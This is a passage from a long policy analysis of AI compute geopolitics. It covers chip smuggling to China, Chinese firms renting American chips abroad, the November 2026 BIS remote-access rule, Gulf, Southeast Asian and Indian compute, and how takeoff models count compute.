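Money and suppliers are more likely to be limits. The chips in the Financial Times report sold for about $23,000 per H100e. At that price, all the compute smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $11 billion, and 2.5 times as much would cost $27 billion, unless newer chips cost less per unit of compute. Smuggling large volumes also requires a few companies that can order thousands of servers without attracting attention. Two cases make up almost 90% of the known smuggled compute, so shutting down one such company can remove a large part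 of the flow, at least until another replaces it.

Enforcement in Southeast Asia has become stricter but still catches little. Malaysia has controlled exports of advanced American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million), according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The officers linked the shipment to a network behind at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. That total is less than 1% of the value missing from Malaysia's export records for 2024 and 2025.

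Inspections can also fail. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment describes a December 2025 Commerce Department inspection of servers that were supposedly in storage but already in China.

Software that checks a chip's location could catch this kind of deception. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without copying its cryptographic identity to a device nearer the server.

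Nvidia began developing location-checking software in 2025, but as an option for data centre operators, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in early December 2026, would make location checks compulsory. The checks would detect more of the chips that had been moved and let Nvidia cut off their buyers sooner, but the chips would keep working.

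The incentive to smuggle probably increased in November 2026, when, in the same week, Nvidia's halt to H200 sales and the BIS rule on rentals narrowed two legal ways of getting American compute. The black market grew when Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its export-control compliance, which may make large diversions harder. Smuggling could plausibly continue to supply 3 or 4% of the world's new compute, but that would require new suppliers on the scale of the Supermicro scheme, and investigators are looking for them.

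## Chinese firms renting American chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on American chips without bringing them into China. It rents them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its code and training data over the internet, and downloads the finished model. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e abroad, more than they got from legal imports, smuggling or Huawei. Until November 2026 most people in the industry thought renting chips this way was legal.

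### How renting works

The distance between a developer and the chips it uses matters little for training. The chips exchange results many times a second and have to be close together, but the developer only sends in data and gets back progress reports. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

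Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. ChinaTalk's claim that network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs therefore looks mistaken. A reader objected under the ChinaTalk article that China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. Delay is not much of a problem for inference either, because a round trip between Beijing and Singapore takes perhaps a tenth of a second, while a model often needs several seconds to write an answer.

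ByteDance is the largest known tenant. Its cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate, which also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. That is about $32,000 per H100e, roughly the construction cost that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2, so the deal is closer to paying for a new cluster than to renting spare capacity.

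Carnegie expects Chinese customers to use much of the compute now under construction in Southeast Asia, which they have reserved under five- to seven-year contracts. TechSpot reports that a Singapore-based data centre executive called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese companies that wanted the best hardware while staying within the rules. Megaspeed, which investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, also sells Chinese companies computing power from Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

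### How much compute Chinese firms rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say.

ChinaTalk therefore assigned a range of possible sizes to each known overseas cluster. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the result by a factor for undiscovered rentals. Random draws from these ranges gave the median and its range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The factor for undiscovered rentals is a guess, much like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. Some of the clusters may also not have been running at the end of 2025. For example, ByteDance's deal with Aolani Cloud, which ChinaTalk cites, was still a plan in March 2026.

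*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets a lower and an upper bound on the amount. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute leaves about 16 million. American AI developers use about 5 million of those, and a review of the smaller buyers rules out another 2 million. The remaining 9 million H100e are all the compute that anyone could rent, so this bound is a poor estimate of how much Chinese companies actually rent.

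The lower bound is 670,000 H100e, the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. The figure is two-thirds of ChinaTalk's median but within its range. Both estimates rely on press reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

King also calculates that rentals of this size would raise China's compute by more than 60%. This implies a starting point of about 1.1 million H100e, roughly China's legal imports plus Huawei's chips. Including smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers, there are 2.1 million H100e inside China, and renting another 670,000 H100e would be an increase of about a third.

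### Why renting seemed legal

From 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" Chinese-owned companies in third countries, so ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not specify whether "for" also covered chips that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to ByteDance. Companies assumed it did not, since BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

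The Biden administration tried to restrict chip renting in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS instead warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial training remained allowed.

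Dropping the Diffusion Rule led exporters to ask whether the 2023 licence requirement for the strongest chips had lapsed too, because the rule had moved that requirement into its own worldwide system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the requirement still applied, and that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence everywhere outside the United States. BIS did not mention renting, and it told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had. China's commerce ministry still objected, and urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

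### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced its remote-access rule on 15 November, four days before it took effect. The limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers applies to all data centres outside the United States. It also covers customers from 21 other arms-embargoed countries and from Macau.

The limit lets a data centre rent up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to Chinese customers without a licence. National Law Review puts the equivalent at 333 B200s or 222 B300s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, and 757 chips running continuously would need about five months to repeat that run. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about 45 times the limit.

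BIS adds up all the compute that Chinese companies get from a data centre, so ten small tenants count the same as one large one. It also adds up data centres that share work and data over a network as if they were one facility, so that an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a large contract over a dozen linked buildings. An operator could still rent out 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, which would be of some use for inference but not for a large training run.

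The 90-day window for data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit closes on 17 February 2027. BIS reviews applications case by case. It has not defined which existing arrangements qualify for the window, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, a contract signed in October for chips that arrive in January may or may not qualify.

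No licence is necessary if the Chinese customer uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products, videos or other content, and the exporter reports this to BIS. This could help ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. But BIS requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, so a cluster also used to train a language model would not qualify. BIS also excludes anything that generates new content.

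A chip supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are and whether Chinese owners control them. If a data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The supplier also has to check whom those customers work for, because the rule applies to customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Singaporean start-up that trained a model for Alibaba would count toward the limit.

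Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month, so Oracle can bring chips into Johor, Malaysia, without this licence. The exemption doesn't cover other licence requirements, and Oracle's supplier would still need a licence if Oracle planned to give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP there.

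The rule does not cover chips in the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it without a licence under this rule. This gap is large because about 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre abroad | licence needed | licence needed |
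| One Chinese company rents more than half of a foreign data centre | widely thought legal | licence needed, and BIS says it always was |
| Chinese companies rent less than half, but more than 757 H100s | no licence | licence needed |
| Chinese companies rent up to 757 H100s | no licence | no licence for the renting |
| Chinese company rents chips in the United States | no licence | no licence |

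### Does BIS have the authority?

The second row of the table is the most disputed. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered chips for a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half its compute, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This reading has some merit, because it is hard to argue that chips ordered for a building with ByteDance as its only tenant are for anyone else. But operators signed contracts while BIS was publicly advising that providing computing capacity needed no licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

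American law gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing time exports none of these. BIS gets around this by regulating the chips. It requires a licence to ship them, and it treats a later switch to serving Chinese customers as a new transfer of the chips inside the host country.

This works less well for chips that were already serving Chinese customers when the rule took effect, because nothing is shipped and the use does not change. That may be why the only penalty BIS threatens for operators who miss the 90-day deadline is future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

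Congress could settle whether export controls cover chips rented through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate has not. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, says existing controls "do not clearly reach" compute rented through the cloud and argues that the Senate's version, S. 3519, defines cloud services too narrowly. BIS earlier supported the bill, which makes it harder for the agency to argue now that it already had the power to control these rentals.

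### Reactions and early effects

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if Washington persisted with its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and accused it of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports.

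Observers on both sides have attributed the rule to politics in Washington. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar, told Global Times that BIS issued the rule hastily because of domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden administration, said it resulted from the scandal around Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If they are right, the rule could be easier to trade away when the two governments negotiate over their truce in January.

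The clearest early change came from Nvidia, before the rule. In early November the company told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This is close to BIS's test of more than half, but far looser than the new limit of 333 B200s without a licence. In a data centre with 36,000 B200s, the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia, Nvidia's policy would have let Chinese customers use about 17,600.

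ByteDance and other tenants can still adapt by helping their landlords apply for licences, moving recommendation work to the rented chips, or looking for capacity in the United States. Renting in another foreign country would not help, because the limit applies worldwide.

### How much compute is at stake

Chinese companies rent between a fifth and a half of all the compute they can use, with a central estimate of a third. The table below adds each estimate of rented compute to the 2.1 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate includes some rentals in American data centres, which the rule does not cover. Nobody has published how many there are, so the last column assumes they are a quarter of the total.

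| Estimate of rented compute | H100e | Share of the Chinese bloc's compute | Share if a quarter is in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 22% | 17% |
| King, reported rentals | 670,000 | 24% | 18% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million | 33% | 25% |
| ChinaTalk, high end | 1.8 million | 46% | 35% |

The rented share also depends on how many chips are smuggled, which is uncertain. If ChinaTalk's median estimate for rentals is right, the share is between 26% and 38% across Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

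The rule therefore probably covers 15 to 45% of the Chinese bloc's compute, most likely around a quarter. Chinese companies would not lose all of it in February 2027, because BIS may grant licences and has no direct way to switch off chips in Malaysia. The larger effect would be on growth. If rented compute stayed at 1.03 million H100e, it would fall from 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 to about 2% a year later, assuming the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Rentals probably grew during 2026, before the rule took effect, so the amount affected is now likely to be larger than these 2025 figures.

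## Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India as holders of compute that either bloc may use

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The total stock at the end of 2025 was 20 million H100 equivalents, so that share is 3.6 million, more than the 3.1 million that Chinese developers could use worldwide. Much of it is in countries closely allied with the United States. The rest is in countries, mainly in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, whose data centres could serve either bloc.

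### Allies and swing holders

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, Britain and most of western Europe can buy American chips without a licence, and several of them have chip controls of their own. In January 2025 the Biden administration listed 18 such partners. Compute in these countries mostly serves the American bloc, but Chinese companies can still rent it, as Tencent has done with 15,000 B200s in Japan.

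Chinese rentals give a starting point for dividing up the 18%. If Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100e abroad and a quarter of that is in the United States, about 770,000 H100e, or 4% of the world's compute, is in other countries. If three-quarters of this is in Southeast Asia, where the largest known deals are, and Chinese tenants use between half and all of the AI compute there, Southeast Asia has 3 to 6% of the world's compute. The Gulf probably adds no more than 2%, judging by its electricity use. Swing holders would then have roughly 3 to 8% in total, and allies and smaller holders the other 10 to 15%. These are guesses, and a few large unreported clusters could change them.

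*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems, which leaves less for the rest of the world than Epoch AI's estimate does. Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as American in the first estimate but not in the second. The two estimates would agree if American companies controlled a little under half of the 18% that Epoch AI places outside the two countries.

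### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf has announced far more compute than it has running. Data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2% of national consumption, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That is an average of 340 megawatts. If all of it had powered AI chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, which provides about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the UAE would have had about 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the world's stock. The true figure must be much lower, since most data centres also run ordinary software.

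The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and is trying to raise a first $2.5 billion from investors, the newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026) reports.

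| Project | Power | H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | 240,000 | due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 1.2 million | under construction |
| UAE campus, complete | 5 GW | 6 million | planned, design under review |
| Humain | more than 6 GW | more than 7 million | planned |

Newer chips will do more work per megawatt, so these conversions may be too low, but delays would reduce a project's share of world compute. The complete Stargate UAE would be 2.4% of the roughly 50 million H100e that the world should have at the end of 2026. If it opened a year later, and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be 1%.

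In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners, according to the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list, and it does not cover Emirati state-owned corporations.

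The exemption also doesn't override BIS's separate rules on how buyers use chips, including the November 2026 limit on Chinese customers. G42 can import chips freely, but its suppliers would need a licence if it planned to rent Chinese companies chips equivalent to more than about 757 H100s.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or BIS renews it. BIS has not explained what becoming an American company would involve. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption rather than restructure the companies.

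Saudi Arabia instead has a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user and which Park says "may be ephemeral". In 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to each of G42 and Humain. Each chip equals about 3.4 to 3.8 H100s by TPP, so each approval covers roughly 120,000 to 130,000 H100e. The two approvals together equal about 0.5% of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2026.

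The UAE received these terms in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 also sold its interests in Huawei. The separation from China is incomplete, because the state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest there and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer is a large tenant of either country's new data centres, and most of the known operators and partners are American.

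The 2026 war with Iran has made the announced figures less reliable. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones.

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them expected a network of smaller sites instead of one campus, possibly with some underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Each extra site needs its own grid connection and backup power, and splitting up the chips makes large training runs less efficient. Inference is less affected, so the change would make the Gulf more useful for serving customers than for training new models.

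In April, Epoch AI expected a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably not to derail the worldwide buildout. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since even the whole of Stargate UAE would be a small part of world compute.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Chinese companies probably rent more compute in Southeast Asia than anywhere else outside China. The known running capacity includes Megaspeed's data centres and ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites amount to about 190,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, if they were as fast on average as the 50,000 it could not find.

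Much of the compute that Chinese companies have reserved in the region is still planned or under construction, so the November licence rule affects announced compute more than compute already in operation.

Singapore matters more as a headquarters and billing location than as a place where chips run. Customers billed there accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. Counting compute by billing address would therefore greatly overstate how much of it is in Singapore.

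The new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore exempts American recipients, as Morrison Foerster notes, so American operators such as Oracle will probably own more of the region's new compute.

In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two numbers could expose missing chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance wanted would draw about 75 megawatts, so a site that reported importing that many but drew only 20 megawatts might be missing some. But chips waiting for installation also draw no power, and neither number shows who rents the chips.

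Malaysia has reasons to cooperate with US export controls. The US Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. But Chinese tenants are a large part of the demand for Malaysian data centres, so strict enforcement could reduce investment in the country.

### India

India has a different choice, between renting compute from American companies and building its own. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced that December that it would spend $17.5 billion in India. Reliance, India's largest private company, is planning a gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar. These are all plans, and they show little about how many AI chips are running in India now.

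The Indian government's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had signed up about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025. Private operators own the chips, and the government subsidises their use by Indian start-ups and researchers. If the average chip is about as fast as an H100, together they provide 0.2% of the world's compute, less than half as much as the cluster ByteDance planned with one operator in Malaysia.

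India is unlikely to serve Chinese developers. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash, and no large Chinese tenant is publicly known there. India also faces looser American export rules than most swing holders. It has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, and it was not among the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November 2026. American chips can go to Indian companies without a licence as long as Chinese companies do not use much of the resulting compute. India therefore counts as a swing holder mostly because it wants to avoid committing to either bloc, and much of its compute may serve Indian developers who belong to neither.

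### What decides whom the chips serve

A data centre in a swing country depends on a chip supplier, an operator, a tenant, a source of power and usually an American licence. Each affects the data centre over a different period.

A Chinese company that rents chips on a five- to seven-year contract decides how to use them, and can train models on them until the operator ends the contract or cuts off access. The operator can also see more of what its tenants do than any government can. An American operator such as Oracle answers directly to American regulators, while a Malaysian or Emirati operator mainly fears losing future chip shipments.

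Licences and chip supply determine what the operator can buy next. No other chips fully replace Nvidia's best for training, and AMD's alternatives need the same American approval. Because the world's stock of compute is growing so fast, Washington has much more influence over the compute a swing country will have in two years than over what it has today.

Electricity is the host government's main contribution. Projects with a total capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections in the United States, and some new AI campuses wait years. Developers go to the Gulf partly because state-owned companies there plan power plants, grids and data centres together. A host that controls the electricity can demand a share of the chips for local use, or shut a site down. But it can't hand American chips over to Chinese users without risking its next shipment.

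Some Emirati-run compute is in the United States and subject to American law. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the two sites could hold almost 100,000 H100e.

### Huawei's offers abroad

A swing country could avoid American licences by buying Chinese chips, but so far Huawei has few to sell. According to press reports from mid-2025, Huawei had approached customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. If all 3,000 were the newer 910C, they would equal about 2,400 H100e, or 2% of what the United States approved for G42.

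The main reason is that Huawei can't meet demand in China. If it exported a tenth of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, all its foreign customers together would receive 88,000, fewer than G42 alone is approved to buy. Washington also discourages buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, which can bring fines and imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

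Huawei's offers could still matter for small government projects, where a few thousand chips are enough and independence from Washington is worth a great deal. They also help a country bargain for better terms from the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to bring countries whose compute either bloc may use under one worldwide system of export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have divided the world into three tiers and required licences for advanced chips and the weights of some of the most capable AI models.

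| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the United States and 18 partners | almost none |
| 2 | most others, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and India | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries | licences refused in almost all cases |

The second-tier limit equals about 50,000 H100s over three years. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have used almost twice that. The approval G42 received in 2025 was for more than twice the limit.

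But a second-tier country could have received more chips than its limit. An approved company from such a country could have received up to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027 on top of that limit. American cloud companies could have built there under a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. SemiAnalysis (2025) expected the rule to hurt independent data centre companies with large projects in Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East, but thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because the large American companies would build more in first-tier countries or take over the projects abroad.

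Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however, and the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued a decision on whether Congress's procedure for reviewing agency rules applied to the announcement (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury then advised exporters to assess the risk of penalties for chips they had shipped since the announcement, because the government has five years to bring such cases. On 19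 November 2026, BIS's remote-access rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which removed the uncertainty about future shipments.

The same November rule brought back a weaker version of the old idea. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that needed licences for advanced chips before the rule added five more. None of them has a fixed allowance. BIS decides on each application, so Washington can be as generous or strict as it likes with each country, but data centre companies find it hard to plan several years ahead.

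### Capping these countries or courting them

The argument for caps starts from how easily chips can be used remotely, which Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, stresses in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Limiting how many chips each country receives limits how many can be diverted or rented out. The Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

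Scarcity has strengthened this case since then. CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits the growth of AI compute, which gives the United States more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use. But this argument concerns who uses the chips more than where they are. A chip that OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi still serves the American bloc, and it may start running sooner there than in an American state with a long queue for power.

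Critics thought the caps would push countries away from the United States. According to Kharon, a risk-data company, BIS complained in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule had undermined relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Switzerland, Israel, Poland and India were all in the second tier. In *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, Seer and Tseng argue that the United States can draw Southeast Asia away from China's influence, even though they describe Malaysia as a critical node in the diversion of chips.

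The strength of this argument depends on whether the countries have another supplier. At present they can't buy large numbers of Huawei chips, so a cap would have reduced their compute without giving China many new customers. That could change in the 2030s if Huawei's output grows beyond what the Chinese market needs. The Gulf states also have capital that the United States wants, since the Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

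The United States has made itself a less reliable partner in other ways. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. A government that fears a repeat has good reason to want open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and chips on its own territory to run them on. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Running one in Riyadh or Mumbai would spread Chinese technology, but it wouldn't add to the Chinese bloc's compute, because the Chinese developer couldn't use those chips for its own research.

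American politics could also change the terms. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, influenced the chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doesn't expect a full reversal whichever party controls Congress, because American cloud companies have invested too much in the Gulf.

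### How much a swing would change the ratio

Suppose the American bloc uses a share A of the world's compute and the Chinese bloc uses a share C. If a share s then goes to Chinese users instead of American ones, the compute gap becomes (A − s) / (C + s). The table uses two starting points and counts as American all compute that Chinese developers do not use, which slightly overstates the American share.

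| Share of world compute that moves | If China starts at 15% | If China starts at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| 2% | 4.9 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 5% | 4.0 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |

The 15% is the central estimate of Chinese use at the end of 2025. The 8% is a low case for the end of 2026. This case is based on China receiving only Huawei's chips during the year, which would leave it with about 6% of the world's compute, and on its rentals abroad not growing, which would add another 2%.

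Moving compute from the American bloc to the Chinese bloc changes the ratio between them mainly by increasing China's total. If the blocs start with 85% and 15% of the world's compute and 5% of the world total moves, the American bloc loses 6% of its compute, which it would replace in about three and a half weeks if its supply grew 2.5-fold a year. The Chinese bloc gains a third, equal to almost four months of growth at the same rate. The relative gain is larger when China starts with less, so a given amount of smuggled or rented compute becomes more valuable to Chinese developers as the controls tighten.

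A shift of 2% would require about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026, a little less than all of Stargate UAE or about 11 clusters of the size that ByteDance planned in Malaysia. Chinese companies already rented about that much abroad in 2025, so a shift of this size is plausible if BIS grants licences generously or its rule is hard to enforce. A shift of 5% would take 2.5 million H100e, which could use up most of what the swing holders have. At 10%, or 5 million H100e, Chinese developers would also have to rent heavily in allied countries or in the United States, where the November rule does not apply.

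## How takeoff models turn compute into speed of progress

Shifting compute between the blocs changes AI progress only to the extent that compute speeds it up. Takeoff models quantify that link, but none of the four main ones represents individual countries. Two use the whole world's compute, one follows a single leading company, and one holds compute constant. Leaving out countries matters little for predicting when the frontier will reach a given level, but it means the models can't be used to estimate the gap between the blocs.

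### Whose compute each model counts

Tom Davidson built the first of these models in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and introduced it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the run's compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His best guess is that training AI that could do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20% of them.

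If chips grew 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency doubled each year, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years. Davidson's median is three years, because investors in his model spend much more once AI has automated about 6% of cognitive work, and AI itself speeds up the research. The model covers the world economy, so the largest training run could belong to any developer in any country.

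Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the world economy. One imaginary planner decides how much the world invests in chips and how to divide them between training and inference. The stock of compute grows with purchases and loses 30% a year to failures and obsolescence. GATE includes a largest training run but no largest developer, and the paper lists the absence of competing AI companies among its limitations. The largest run starts at 5 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. That is 0.5% of the compute available for inference in the model's first year, and the planner can raise the share freely.

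The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027. It counts only the leading AI company's compute, leaving out both Chinese and American rivals, and divides it in fixed percentages among training, experiments and AI systems that write code. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also centred on one leading company, and put its power use at about 10 gigawatts by December 2027.

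The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts twice in 2026. Its main milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group reported changes to its forecasting model and slightly earlier dates.

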